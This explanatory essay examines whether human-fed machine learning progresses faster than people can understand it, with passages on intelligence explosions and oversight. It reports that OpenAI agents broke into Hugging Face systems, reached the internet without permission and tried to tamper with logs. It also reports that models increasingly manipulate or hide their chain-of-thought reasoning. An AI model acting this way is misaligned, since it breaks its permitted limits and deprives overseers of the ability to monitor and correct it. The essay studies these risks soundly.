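# Machine learning sped up by constant human input, and the argument that its pace could outrun human understanding

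## What drives machine learning and what the argument claims

Machine learning is the branch of computing in which programs learn their behaviour from examples, rather than from rules written out by a programmer. An engineer sets up a large mathematical function full of adjustable numbers, called *parameters*, and runs examples through it. An algorithm changes the numbers slightly whenever the output is wrong. The finished program is called a *model*. The most capable general-purpose models at any given time are called *frontier models*. In 2026 they include GPT-6 Astra, from the American company OpenAI, and Claude Opus 5, from its competitor Anthropic.

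People contribute to machine learning at every stage. Designers supply research ideas and code, manufacturers supply chips, investors supply money, and many others, including web page authors, paid raters, doctors and chatbot users, supply data and feedback. Together, these contributions make up *human input*. It is now common to argue that, with this constant input, models improve faster than people come to understand them, and to worry that large changes could follow that the makers never foresaw. To judge the argument, readers need to know something about what the input consists of and what "understand" means here.

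### How people make a model

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis of research written with guidance from over 100 experts, divides the making of a general-purpose AI system into six stages that overlap in practice.

Machine learning begins with data. Developers and hired data workers collect text and images, remove duplicates and filter the rest. Developers who sell in the European Union publicly disclose some of their sources on a form, the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports more than 10 trillion tokens of text (a token is a word or a fragment of one). It lists public web archives, OpenAI's own web crawls, material from partner organisations, conversations from OpenAI's products, and examples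 that vendors and "experienced professionals" wrote to order.

The next stage is *pretraining*, in which the model works through the text and predicts the next token at each point. The algorithm compares each prediction with what the human author wrote and adjusts the parameters slightly to make the right answer more likely. According to Bengio and colleagues, this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Chip manufacturers supply this hardware, which some developers own and others rent. The result is a *base model*, which has absorbed a lot of information and can continue a piece of text fluently but is not yet much use as an assistant.

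*Post-training* turns it into one, using fewer chips and much more labour. One method is reinforcement learning from human feedback. Raters compare several answers to the same question and mark which is better. Developers typically train a second model to predict those marks. The main model then answers new questions, the second model scores the answers, and the algorithm adjusts the main model to make high-scoring answers more likely. That score is the *reward signal*, and training pushes the model to raise it, whatever it measures, sometimes with results that nobody wanted. Nieman Lab, a publication of Harvard's Nieman Foundation, describes the raters on one platform, Outlier, as remote workers who earn an hourly wage for labelling data, drafting test prompts and grading outputs for accuracy and grammar.

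The other method needs no rater when a computer can check the answer. The computer can run a piece of code to see whether it works, or compare a mathematical result with the known solution, and the outcome becomes the reward signal. This lets a model improve by trial and error on a huge number of tasks. But most human work can't be checked this way. According to a feature from The Verge and New York Magazine, which the Chinese portal 凤凰网 carried as *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), AI companies responded by paying professionals to build the missing tests, at a total cost of billions of dollars. Hundreds of people on a single project wrote sample questions, then ideal answers, then long checklists of what makes an answer ideal. Managers never told a copywriter on the project whose model she was training or for what purpose.

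Mercor, a company that recruits experts to train AI models, hired over 30,000 contractors in 2025, and Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income* reports that a dermatologist can earn up to $250 an hour there. Dagens PS's *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI* describes experts who write clinical cases, legal questions and mathematical problems hard enough to make the model fail, and then correct its answers. So even training on checkable answers depends on people, who have to keep finding tasks that are still too hard for the model.

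After post-training, engineers build the model into a usable system, with a chat window, web access, filters and other tools, and the company releases it. Users then become a source of training data too. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), which covers Claude Opus 5, says that training may draw on thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, on chats and coding sessions from users who allow it, and on employees' use of internal versions. OpenAI reported on its form that it trained Astra on user interactions with its other products, including ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex, but not on interactions with Astra itself.

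Both models went on the European market within a month of their latest data. OpenAI's latest data for Astra date from 6 August 2026, and the model went on the market on 3 September. For Claude Opus 5, both dates fall in July. The companies' summaries give little detail on other points. AIAL's *Claude Opus 5*, an independent evaluation, finds that Anthropic describes its data mostly in general terms, and neither company reports in its summary how much of a model's skill comes from raters, from experts and from users.

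### The human-fed loop and recursive self-improvement

The cycle above depends on people. If the raters, engineers and chip suppliers all stopped work, there would be no next version. In *recursive self-improvement*, by contrast, AI systems build better AI systems with little or no human work. The two are easy to confuse because there are many intermediate cases.

In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) separate three claims. The first is that AI can assist research. The second is that better AI can make that assistance more productive, which closes a feedback loop. The third is that a research process can become autonomous enough to keep improving itself. They argue that evidence for the first claim does not establish either of the others, and that a feedback loop need not keep accelerating, because chips, energy, data, experiment time and human decisions can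 all hold it back.

Frontier development in 2026 is somewhere in between. OpenAI has already used GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 to generate part of Astra's training data, and Anthropic also trains on synthetic data. But the companies still chose the purposes, and people supplied the rest.

People disagree publicly about whether AI self-improvement has begun partly because they define it differently. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who uses the term for AI's growing ability to build its successors and says this "is starting to happen across the industry". Bloomberg's *OpenAI Top Scientist Urges ‘Extreme Caution’ With Pace of AI* (2026) uses the term only for improvement without human intervention, which OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expects soon. In Common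 Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*, Meta's chief AI officer also attributes self-improvement to forthcoming models.

The argument that the pace of machine learning could outrun human understanding would apply even if people did all the work, provided they did it fast enough. Recursive self-improvement would strengthen the argument by speeding up development and by removing people from work they might have learned from.

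### Four things that "understanding" can mean

People who say nobody understands these models and people who say developers understand them well enough are often talking about different things, of which there are at least four.

One kind of understanding is knowing how a model works inside. A developer can print out every parameter of its own model and still be unable to say which computation produced a given answer. Another kind is predicting what a model can do. According to Dagens PS, Bogdan Grechuk, a mathematician at the University of Leicester who trains models for a data company, described building problems he was sure no model would solve for two years, then giving them to the latest ChatGPT and getting the answer within half an hour. He may know well how such models are built, but he was wrong about what they could do.

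Another kind of understanding is being able to follow the work that built the model, including the code, the experiments and the reasons for each choice. The audits that Bodkin and colleagues propose would test this. Researchers would have to explain the design and behaviour of their own contribution without AI help, or stop work on it. They would not have to explain the root causes of a model's behaviour beyond what the industry in general can explain, so a team could pass without understanding how its model works internally.

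Bodkin and colleagues also distinguish two ways people could lose track of the work. AI might produce something too difficult for any expert to understand, or more than anybody has time to read. They expect volume to become a problem long before difficulty does. More reviewers or slower output would help with volume but do little for work that no reviewer can understand.

The last is anticipating social effects. In July 2026 a United Nations scientific panel published a preliminary report on AI. *联合国专家组警告：AI发展速度已超越科学认知和监管能力* (2026), from the Chinese news service 财联社, reports that the panel could not say whether productivity gains from AI would lead to wider economic growth, or how AI would affect jobs. Perfect knowledge of a model's internals would not settle either question, because the answers depend on what employers, workers and governments do.

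People can also have one of these kinds of understanding without another outside computing. Bayer began selling aspirin in 1899, and doctors could predict fairly well what a tablet would do to a headache, but the pharmacologist John Vane did not work out the mechanism until 1971. A shortfall in one kind of understanding is therefore weak evidence of a shortfall in another. *Foresight*, the ability to say before training or release what a system will do and what will follow, depends mainly on prediction and on anticipating social effects.

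### The argument, premise by premise

Set out in order, the argument runs like this:

1. People never stop supplying the inputs, so the pace of development is high or rising.
2. Human understanding of the models grows more slowly than their capabilities.
3. Developers release the models, and people use them, before understanding catches up.
4. Therefore large-scale changes can occur that the makers did not foresee.

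Premise 1 combines two disputed claims, that development is speeding up and that people still drive it. Constant human input does not by itself produce a rising pace, or even a steady one, because each further improvement may require more input than the last. Bengio and colleagues consider it plausible that progress to 2030 could slow, continue at its recent rate or accelerate dramatically. In *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), Paul Christiano, who helped to invent training on human feedback, expects much faster gains within a year or two as AI starts to automate AI research.

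Premise 2 has support from Yoshua Bengio, co-chair of the UN panel, who said at the launch of its report that AI capabilities were outrunning both scientific understanding and governments' ability to adapt their rules. Bengio and colleagues also describe an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers. Because capabilities grow quickly and evidence about risks arrives slowly, acting early may lock in measures that do not work, while waiting may leave society exposed. Three disputes about developers' understanding bear on premise 2: whether they can predict what training will produce, whether they know how their models work, and whether they can still follow the work that builds them. One of the two main replies to the argument also challenges premise 2, on the grounds that developers can understand enough in time even if they never understand everything.

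Premise 3 depends on what developers choose to do, since a developer could finish assessing a system before releasing it. Whether companies and governments can keep development from outpacing understanding is therefore a dispute about premise 3, and also about the words "never stop" in premise 1.

The conclusion is only that unforeseen large-scale changes *can* occur, which is a modest claim. It might well be true even if premise 1 were false, because slow technologies have also had effects their makers did not expect. Speed leaves less time to notice and correct one surprise before the next. Cases in which human feedback changed a system in ways its developers did not intend are relevant to the "unforeseen" part of the claim, though most of them concern a single product. The other main reply, which concerns the "large-scale" part, is that firms and institutions adopt new technology slowly,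 however fast the models improve, and that this leaves time to adjust.

### The timing condition

Premise 2 compares two speeds. Sienicki and Sienicki write the comparison as a gap, *G(t) = C*<sub>AI</sub>*(t) − C*<sub>control</sub>*(t)*, where *C*<sub>AI</sub> is what AI systems can consequentially do and *C*<sub>control</sub> is people's combined capacity to understand, evaluate, constrain and interrupt them. The gap widens whenever *C*<sub>AI</sub> grows faster than *C*<sub>control</sub>. They acknowledge that neither quantity has an agreed measure, so nobody can yet calculate with the formula.

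Their other formulation needs only a calendar:

*τ*<sub>AI</sub> < *τ*<sub>response</sub>

The left side is the typical time between deployments of consequential capability changes. The right side is the time people need to both assess such a change and put an adequate response in place. When the inequality holds, the next change arrives before people have finished responding to the last.

Suppose, for example, that a new generation of models comes out every 4 months, and that assessing and responding to each one takes 10 months from its release. Generations come out in months 0, 4, 8, 12 and so on. In month 9, the three released in months 0, 4 and 8 are in use without a completed assessment. The number drops to two in month 10, when the first assessment finishes, and returns to three in month 12, when another generation comes out. It keeps alternating between two and three, with an average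 of 10 ÷ 4 = 2.5.

That is a constant lag. Understanding is always behind, by the same 10 months, and it never falls further behind. (The lag may still come to matter more, if each generation differs more from its predecessor than the one before did, or if the interval shrinks. At one generation every 2 months, five would always be waiting.)

For a *growing* backlog the argument needs a further assumption, namely that the capacity to assess falls short of the flow. The example quietly supposed that there was always a team free to start on release day. Suppose instead that the number of teams is fixed and that each handles one generation at a time, in order of release:

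| Assessment teams | Generations still unassessed after 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 of 15 | 18 of 30 |
| 2 | 4 of 15 | 7 of 30 |
| 3 | 2 of 15 | 2 of 30 |

The threshold is again 2.5. Models arrive at the same speed in every row, but the lag stays constant with three teams and grows without limit with one or two. A single team could avoid the queue by moving to the newest model each time it finished an assessment, but it would then skip three in every five generations.

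*Flow-by-Flow* (2026) identifies the same condition in human checking of AI outputs where errors have serious consequences. When reviewers' capacity is limited and slow to grow, and producing more material is easy, "review becomes nominal once the volume of material persistently exceeds capacity". The excess must persist, because a temporary surge leaves only a temporary queue. The paper proposes limiting what enters review. It cautions against handing the judgment to AI, which would introduce the errors that review exists to catch. Because the paper covers individual outputs, it supports the reasoning about queues but doesn't establish whether assessors of frontier models are short of capacity.

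Sienicki and Sienicki caution that the inequality does not show that existing safeguards are inadequate, or even that the gap between capability and control is widening. Existing restrictions may cover the new behaviour, a developer may postpone deployment until the response is ready, and the size of each change matters as well as its frequency. They give no measurements of either interval. In the invented example, three unassessed generations might need no new safeguards if they only answer a little faster and keep the same permissions, but even one unassessed generation might be too risky if it has just gained the ability to act on a company's payment systems.

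## The case that speed defeats understanding

The oldest part of this position concerns how much anyone can know about a machine that learns, regardless of speed. Later writers added arguments about how fast machines act, and then about how fast they improve.

### Turing's ignorant teacher

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) suggested that instead of programming an adult mind line by line, an engineer could build a simple "child machine" and educate it, partly through rewards and punishments. If it learned badly, the engineer would try another design and keep the better one. Turing remarked that the teacher would often know very little about what was going on inside the machine, but might still predict its behaviour to some extent. In ordinary computing, by contrast, a programmer tries to keep a clear picture of the machine's state at every step.

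Turing used the point to answer an objection from Ada Lovelace, who wrote in 1843 that Charles Babbage's planned Analytical Engine could do only what people knew how to order it to do. Turing thought it strange to say this about a machine whose teacher couldn't describe its workings.

The teacher's ignorance comes from the method, since even a teacher who spent thirty years on one machine would still be shaping it from outside. Turing also thought the teacher could partly predict the machine's behavior, so his remark supports the claim that people won't understand its internal workings, but only weakly supports the claim that they won't foresee what it does. An argument for large changes that nobody foresaw still has to explain why a teacher who can partly predict the machine would fail to see them coming.

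### Wiener on machines that act too fast to correct

In 1960, Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), challenged the complacent belief that a machine can never exceed its maker. His *Science* article "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation" uses the game-playing program as a counterexample.

A game-playing program can score each possible position by adding up weighted features, such as the number of pieces left, and pick the move that leads to the best score. The programmer chooses the first set of weights. But the program can also go back over the games it has played and change the weights to fit the ones it won, and from then on it plays by weights its programmer did not choose. Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, wrote a checkers program that learned to play better than he did and beat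 him, even though he knew the rules and had written the code.

Wiener granted that people might eventually understand any machine they could build, but denied that they would understand it soon enough. A machine may finish its task before anybody has worked out how it is doing it, in which case even correct criticism comes too late to help. He compared this to a driver who sees a wall but hits it before he can brake. He concluded that understanding has to advance in step with performance, because otherwise people would control their machines only in theory.

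The last step in the argument is that if a machine acts fast and nobody can undo its actions, its makers must specify the right purpose before they switch it on. Wiener imagined a machine that learns to direct a war. It cannot practise on real wars, so it practises on war games and learns to win by whatever rule the games use for victory. If that rule differs from what the country wants, the machine may win by that rule and sacrifice the country. Somebody would notice and step in if the machine were slow, but a fast machine could act before anyone did.

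This argument is stronger than Turing's remark because it explains how a maker who knows a great deal could still lose control. But it applies only if the harm is irreversible, or at least hard to reverse, and nothing else that works at machine speed is available to stop it. A lost game of checkers meets neither condition. Samuel rejected Wiener's conclusion in the same journal later that year.

Wiener worried about how fast a machine acts once it is running, while people in 2026 mostly worry about how fast one model replaces another. His demand that understanding keep step with performance covers both problems. Even a model that takes a week over every answer could be replaced before anyone has tested it properly. Slowing releases would solve that problem, but a company that released one model per decade could still have Wiener's if the model moved money in milliseconds.

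### Good's machine that designs machines

Irving John Good, a British statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, described how machines could improve without a human teacher. In "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine" (1965), he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, Good argued, such a machine could design a better machine than people can, and that machine could design a still better one. The result would be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. Good added that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

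That proviso has become famous as a warning. Good meant it, but he also favoured building the machine, and his essay opens by claiming that human survival depends on building one early.

The reasoning has a gap because a feedback loop need not keep accelerating, as Sienicki and Sienicki warn. An explosion requires the designers to improve faster than further improvements get harder to find. Good treated this as certain, but sixty years later researchers have tried to estimate whether it holds.

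### A narrowing window

A simpler version of the argument predates the current talk of AI systems doing AI research. In *A Moment in Time for AI* (2024), Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, wrote that the capabilities of neural networks were emerging faster than understanding of their underlying principles. His remark would hold even if people wrote every line of the code.

In June 2026 he and Robert West, a researcher at the Swiss technical university EPFL, published an editorial in *Science* called "A narrowing window to understand AI". It describes three trends that they expect to make AI systems harder to understand.

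One argument that speed defeats understanding is that AI systems increasingly design and refine other AI systems, in repeated cycles and in mathematical spaces with so many dimensions that human intuition is little help. TechRadar's *Microsoft CSO acknowledges that humans are struggling to keep up with AI* calls the result operational opacity, meaning people can see that performance has improved but not what improved it.

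AI agents, which use tools to carry out tasks over many steps, also talk more and more to each other. Horvitz and West think that in large networks these exchanges could drift away from human language and patterns of reasoning. The agents would still coordinate well, but outside observers would find it increasingly hard to tell how they reached a decision.

The remaining trend is about people. An agent that works with somebody for months collects a detailed picture of that person, including, in the editorial's words, "latent drivers such as fear, uncertainty, and the need for social belonging", while the user gains no comparable picture of the agent. Pettersen (2026), in *When the Creation Becomes Opaque*, an essay on the editorial, treats this imbalance as a form of power even if the system wants nothing. Systems that companies tune for approval may also reduce friction, and so weaken the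 curiosity and scepticism that lead users to ask questions. Horvitz and West's subtlest worry is that people will stop wanting to understand, which research into models would not help with.

Their requests are fairly modest. They do not expect anyone to follow every parameter, and think partial understanding is useful, particularly when it exposes a risk before people depend on the system. According to TechRadar, they want systems that contribute to their own development to produce explanations and supporting material that people can examine. They want researchers to study networks of agents and encourage forms of communication that people can read. They also want evaluations that look more like real use, because a model may recognise a test and answer as the testers expect. 刘 (2026), in *《科学》：AI对人类的理解已开始超越人类对AI的理解*, a report for the Chinese newspaper 科技日报, adds that they think people must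 monitor how systems change their own goals and judgement as well as what the systems do.

Developers already use AI to build AI, but the drift of agents' language is a forecast of what Horvitz and West say could happen. A system can be asked to explain its own contribution to its successor, but somebody then has to check the explanation.

### A developer's account

Jakub Pachocki's version of the case comes from inside OpenAI. Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, a post of 6 September, describes AI as "grown more than designed". Training repeats one simple optimisation step an enormous number of times, and the product is a system of great complexity that nobody planned in detail. Researchers can find small mechanisms inside it, much as neuroscientists do in a brain, but they have no description of the whole that a person could fully understand. This is Turing's teacher again, with far more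 pupils' notes to read. (Anthropic's Dario Amodei made the race between this kind of research and rising capability the subject of an essay in 2025.)

Pachocki goes further than Turing on prediction. Large training runs, he writes, are fundamentally experiments, and their results sometimes surprise the people who run them. The results also become harder to interpret as the systems become more capable. This is partly because current methods improve easily measured skills faster than hard-to-measure ones, so test scores give an increasingly lopsided picture. It is also hard to establish exactly how capable a model is once it exceeds people on many different tasks.

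A model has to *generalise*, or behave sensibly in situations that its training did not contain. Pachocki says that researchers have no satisfactory theory of when this works and are unlikely to develop one soon without help from more powerful AI. His example is the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents kept to one boundary by not trying to manipulate people, but they ignored others, against the spirit of values that OpenAI had taught them in different settings.

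Without a theory, developers have to monitor their models. OpenAI's main method has been to read the *chain of thought*, the reasoning that a reasoning model writes out before it answers. OpenAI rewards the answer and tries not to grade the reasoning, so that training does not directly push the model to disguise it. Pachocki reports that the company can rely on this method less and less, for three reasons. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people, other AI systems and tools, and OpenAI has to supervise many of those messages. Models have also become better at manipulating their own reasoning and at solving problems without writing anything down.

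This may be the most useful evidence in the post, because it is a specific case of a tool for understanding getting worse as models improve. But Pachocki gives no figures for the decline, and he hopes that new techniques will reverse it. He also does not describe the internal results behind his "strong expectation" that progress can continue at its present speed into recursive self-improvement.

Pachocki also gives a reason to doubt that capability and understanding are simply racing each other. Learning from human feedback and reading the chain of thought are two of the best tools developers have had, and he says both grew out of general progress in AI. Developers could not read a chain of thought until reasoning models existed. He also says that GPT-6 Astra, the more capable model, is significantly better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning that it tries more reliably to do what people would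 consider right. If understanding partly depends on capability, holding back capability might hold back understanding too. Pachocki fears that this help from capability will not come fast enough. He wants developers to be ready to slow down, but he directs OpenAI's research towards self-improvement because he sees no other way to stay at the frontier.

### Putting numbers on Good's explosion

The most detailed modern statement of Good's argument is *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). Pachocki and Horvitz are among its 22 authors, as is Yoshua Bengio, who led the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Some of the same people wrote these documents, so the agreement between them is less impressive than it looks.

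Chan and colleagues define an intelligence explosion as an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of advances into months or less. They concentrate on software. A developer can use a better model for research almost immediately, whereas better chips have to wait for factories. Frontier companies employ thousands of researchers, but Chan and colleagues estimate that one leading developer could run the equivalent of millions of top researchers if AI systems reached expert level and cost about as much to run as current ones.

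OpenAI can generate roughly 10<sup>13</sup> tokens a day. In one set of tests, models produced about 500,000 tokens on tasks that would take a person a working day. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 20 million researcher-days of work per day, and Chan and colleagues allow for an error of a factor of ten either way. This estimates how much text the chips could produce, but it doesn't establish whether 20 million researchers could each find something useful to do.

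For that they use a standard equation from the economics of innovation:

d*A*/d*t* = *A*<sup>1−β</sup> *E*<sup>λ</sup>

Here *A* is the quality of AI software and *E* is the amount of effective research labour. The number λ measures how much extra labour speeds up progress, and β measures how much harder further improvement becomes as the software gets better. Chan and colleagues assume that once AI systems do all the research, *E* rises in proportion to *A*, because software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many automated researchers on the same chips. The growth rate of *A* is then proportional to *A*<sup>λ−β</sup>. Each improvement makes the next one come sooner if λ is larger than β, but progress fades if λ is smaller. An explosion therefore requires the ratio λ/β, which they call *r*, to exceed 1, a condition that Good left out.

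Ho and Whitfill (2025), whose estimates Chan and colleagues use, found central values of *r* between 1.2 and 1.9 in three subfields of AI research. Averaging across the subfields gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so each doubling of software quality takes about 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, progress is more than ten times faster after about 17 months. The next table compares this result with two others that use the same first doubling time and β but a lower *r*.

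| Value of *r* | Each doubling, compared with the last | Time for nine doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 1.39 (average of the central estimates) | 24% shorter | 17 months |
| 1 | same length | 40.5 months |
| 0.73 (low end of the range for one subfield) | 21% longer | about 98 months |

So the answer varies from a year and a half to eight years, depending on *r*, which nobody knows well. In two of the three subfields, the 90% range for *r* includes values below 1. Chan and colleagues acknowledge this and explain why their estimates could be too high or too low. Computing power grew rapidly over the period studied, and some of the gains that the method credits to researchers may have come from the extra chips, which would make the estimates too high. Most of the estimates also leave out improvements that developers make after pretraining, which would make them too low.

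The equation also can't hold indefinitely. Its doublings keep getting shorter, so software quality would become infinite after about 19 months, a defect Chan and colleagues acknowledge. Real research has steps that must happen in sequence, and *r* must eventually fall below 1 as progress approaches physical limits.

The equation leaves out other obstacles. It is unclear whether experiments need more computing power in proportion to the growth of frontier models. If they do, the limited data available suggest that software alone could not produce an explosion. Training data may run short in fields such as biology, where a model can't test its attempts on a computer. Some research tasks may be hard to automate. A large training run can take three months or more, which limits how often a new generation can appear unless developers find ways to keep improving the same model. Chan and colleagues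 conclude that an explosion is possible and consistent with the evidence, but that automation has not yet raised productivity enough to set one off.

They describe three ways in which an explosion could do harm, one of which is by leaving less time to respond. They distinguish computer security, where attack and defence are both largely digital and AI could speed up both, from biology. In biology, AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but this would help the threat more than the remedy, because a virus spreads by itself, while somebody has to manufacture a vaccine, distribute it and give it to each person.

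Oversight could also weaken. As people do less of the research, they have fewer chances to notice faults, and in time they lose the expertise to recognise them. A model with the wrong aims might then pass those aims to its successors. Chan and colleagues also cite the Hugging Face incident as an example of systems getting outside their limits. OpenAI had set about 1,200 agents to work on security tests in isolation from one another. The agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission and tried to tamper with the records of their actions.

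The third harm is political. Checks between states, companies and branches of government work only while no party can vastly outthink the rest, and an intelligence explosion might let one party do so. This harm has the least to do with understanding, because a government could understand its systems perfectly and still use them to seize power.

Chan and colleagues acknowledge how uncertain these effects are. AI systems might become superhuman at mathematics or hacking long before they are superhuman in general, which would give people more time. Experiments, supply chains and regulation could delay new technologies even if the models were highly capable. AI might also speed up safety research.

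### What depends on AI doing the research

These writers often appear together as one tradition, but their claims rest on different conditions.

| Claim | Who makes it | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| The people who train a machine don't know how it works inside | Turing, Pachocki | People shape the machine by training |
| A machine finishes a harmful action before anybody can stop it | Wiener | The machine acts quickly and nobody can undo the result |
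| Agents become harder to follow while they learn more about their users | Horvitz and West | Firms and individuals use agents widely |
| New capabilities arrive before society has dealt with the last ones | Chan and colleagues | Development is fast, whoever does it |
| Researchers lose the skill to find faults in the work | Chan and colleagues | AI does much of the research |
| Progress accelerates without more human input | Good, Chan and colleagues | AI does nearly all the research, and *r* stays above 1 |

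Only the last two rows and Horvitz and West's point about systems that design systems require AI to do the research. Someone who thinks an intelligence explosion is a fantasy can still accept the other four rows, which are enough to support the modest conclusion that large, unforeseen changes *can* occur.

People can therefore easily apply evidence to the wrong claim. A low estimate of *r* would count against Good's argument but not Wiener's. Similarly, a company's report that AI writes most of its code is weak evidence about whether progress will accelerate, but it is relevant to whether its engineers still get the practice they need.

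### A lag or a widening gap

For irreversible harm, Wiener's argument can hold without any acceleration, because a constant lag in human understanding is enough. If an irreversible action takes a minute and people need an hour to understand it, they understand it too late, even if the delay hasn't grown since last year.

If people can repair the harm, it matters a lot whether the gap grows. The earlier example assumed a release every 4 months, 10 months to assess each one, and enough teams to assess them all, which left an average of 2.5 generations unassessed. Three changes to those invented figures correspond to three positions in the debate.

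Suppose that releases still come every 4 months, but each generation is harder to interpret than the last, as Pachocki reports, until an assessment takes 20 months. Five generations are then waiting to be assessed. The gap has doubled even though development has not sped up, and people may have done all the work. This is probably the strongest version of the case that doesn't assume an intelligence explosion, and it depends more on how hard the models are to interpret than on how fast they are developed.

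If automated research made releases ten times as frequent, about one every 12 days, and an assessment still took 10 months, the number of releases awaiting assessment would rise to 25. This prospect alarms Chan and colleagues, who describe recent progress as rapid but largely steady and regard an explosion as a break from that pattern.

But faster development does not by itself rule out an equal speedup in assessment. If AI also made assessment ten times faster, it would take one month instead of ten, and the lag would return to its original 2.5 generations.

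The disagreement is therefore about whether AI can help assessment and response as much as it helps development. It plausibly can for some tasks, such as searching code for security holes, but it mostly can't when the response is vaccinating people or passing a law. AI can speed up understanding only in part, because it can prepare the evidence quickly but a person still needs time to read it and think about it. Accepting an AI system's judgment instead would save that time, but Chan and colleagues call the reliable use of AI for oversight an unsolved problem.

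## The case that makers can understand enough in time

People on this side of the debate think makers can manage without completely understanding a frontier model, and can learn what they need to know before much goes wrong. Arthur Samuel, whose checkers program had learned to beat him, made an early version of this argument.

### Samuel's answer to Wiener

Samuel published his refutation in September 1960, four months after Wiener warned that criticism of a fast machine might come too late. Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* reproduces the refutation's central passage. Samuel wrote that a machine is not a genie and has no will, and that, apart from the odd malfunction, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". Any intentions it seems to have, he argued, are the programmer's, or "subsidiary intentions" that the machine derives from them by rules the programmer also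 specified.

Samuel kept this view for decades. In *Artificial Intelligence* (1962), he called the technology "neither a myth nor a threat to man", although he noted that only one of the field's two main approaches aimed to fully understand the intellectual processes involved.

Part of his answer holds up well, because everything in a modern model still comes from data, code and reward signals that people chose or at least allowed. A developer who finds a fault can therefore change the data or the reward signal, or give the model fewer permissions.

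It no longer follows that the makers know what they have put in. In a *Fortune* feature, *Will the computer outwit man?*, Burck (1964) repeated the usual assumption of the time that people must tell a computer in minute detail what to do and how. If that were true of frontier models, an engineer could in principle read the instructions and find out what would happen. But a frontier model learns its behaviour in training, so almost all of that behaviour falls under Samuel's "subsidiary intentions", and nobody can follow how it was derived.

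Samuel's point about the will also misses Wiener's target, because Wiener's war machine needs no will of its own to do its damage.

In *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, Samuel (1981) still considered Wiener's fears "largely unjustified". But he also recalled that Wiener had been too complacent in 1952, when he thought computers would be unable to store and process information, which became their main use. Samuel excused him because nobody could have foreseen how fast and complex computers would become. In saying so, he conceded a good deal to people who worry that makers cannot foresee how their machines will develop.

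### Steam engines and ether

In December 2017, at the field's main conference, the Google researcher Ali Rahimi compared machine learning to alchemy because many of its methods worked without anybody knowing why. Yann LeCun, who directed AI research at Facebook, replied the next day that the comparison was insulting and wrong (Synced, 2017). He blamed attitudes like Rahimi's for the field's neglect of neural networks in the 1980s, arguing that researchers had passed over a working method because they lacked a theory for it.

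LeCun argued mainly from history that engineers usually build a thing before anyone can explain it. The telescope, the steam engine, the airplane and radio were among his examples. Similarly, surgeons in Boston operated on patients under ether in 1846, and researchers still argue about exactly how general anaesthetics produce unconsciousness.

One objection is that these inventions drew on more science than LeCun's list suggests. VentureBeat quotes the AI ethics researcher Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who says that engineering of this kind historically rested on natural science. He is partly right about the steam engine, since its builders already knew from seventeenth-century experiments that air has pressure and that a vacuum can do work. But ether worked even though the surgeons who first used it knew almost nothing about how it acted on the brain.

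Pace is a more serious problem for the comparison. According to Quanta Magazine (2021), the laws of thermodynamics became apparent only after a long and confusing period of experiment in which engineers gradually improved the steam engine. Thomas Newcomen built his first practical engine in 1712, and Sadi Carnot published the founding work of the theory in 1824, so engineers had 112 years with slowly changing machines before the theory began.

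Doctors had an even more stable object to study. Ether is the same molecule today as in 1846, so whatever they learned about the dose stayed true. Chloroform came into use in 1847 and within months killed a healthy fifteen-year-old, Hannah Greener. The London physician John Snow later worked out from practical experience how to control the dose, and made chloroform safer decades before Goodman Levy showed in 1911 how light doses could fatally disturb the heart.

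Experience with one AI model may not last as long. OpenAI had released and superseded GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 by the time Astra appeared. The underlying method changes more slowly, however, and the same faults, such as flattery, turn up in one model after another. Knowledge of why training tends to produce flattery can therefore carry over to later models, but a clean test result for one model is weak evidence about its successor.

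Rahimi asked for roughly this kind of knowledge in *Response to Yann LeCun*. He denied that the problem was a shortage of theory. He wanted simple experiments and simple theorems, so that people could share what they had learned and newcomers would not have to see the methods as magic. This work is much easier than developing a theory of learning comparable to thermodynamics, and it could probably keep up with new releases.

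### Learning from release

Developers who can't work out everything in advance might learn the rest from users. OpenAI has made this argument for years. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, argued in *Planning for AGI and Beyond* (February 2023) for releasing a series of increasingly powerful systems, so that the company could gain experience with each and society could adapt while the stakes were fairly low. Two months later, in *Our Approach to AI Safety*, the company added that it could not learn everything in a laboratory, because it could not predict all the ways people would use or abuse its products.

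An invented example shows why a trial release is reasonable. Suppose a fault appears in one conversation in a million. A developer that tests 10,000 conversations has about a 99% chance of missing it. If the product handles 100 million conversations a day, a full release will produce the fault about 100 times on the first day. A trial release to one user in a hundred will produce it about once, so the developer can find the fault while exposing about a hundredth as many users to it.

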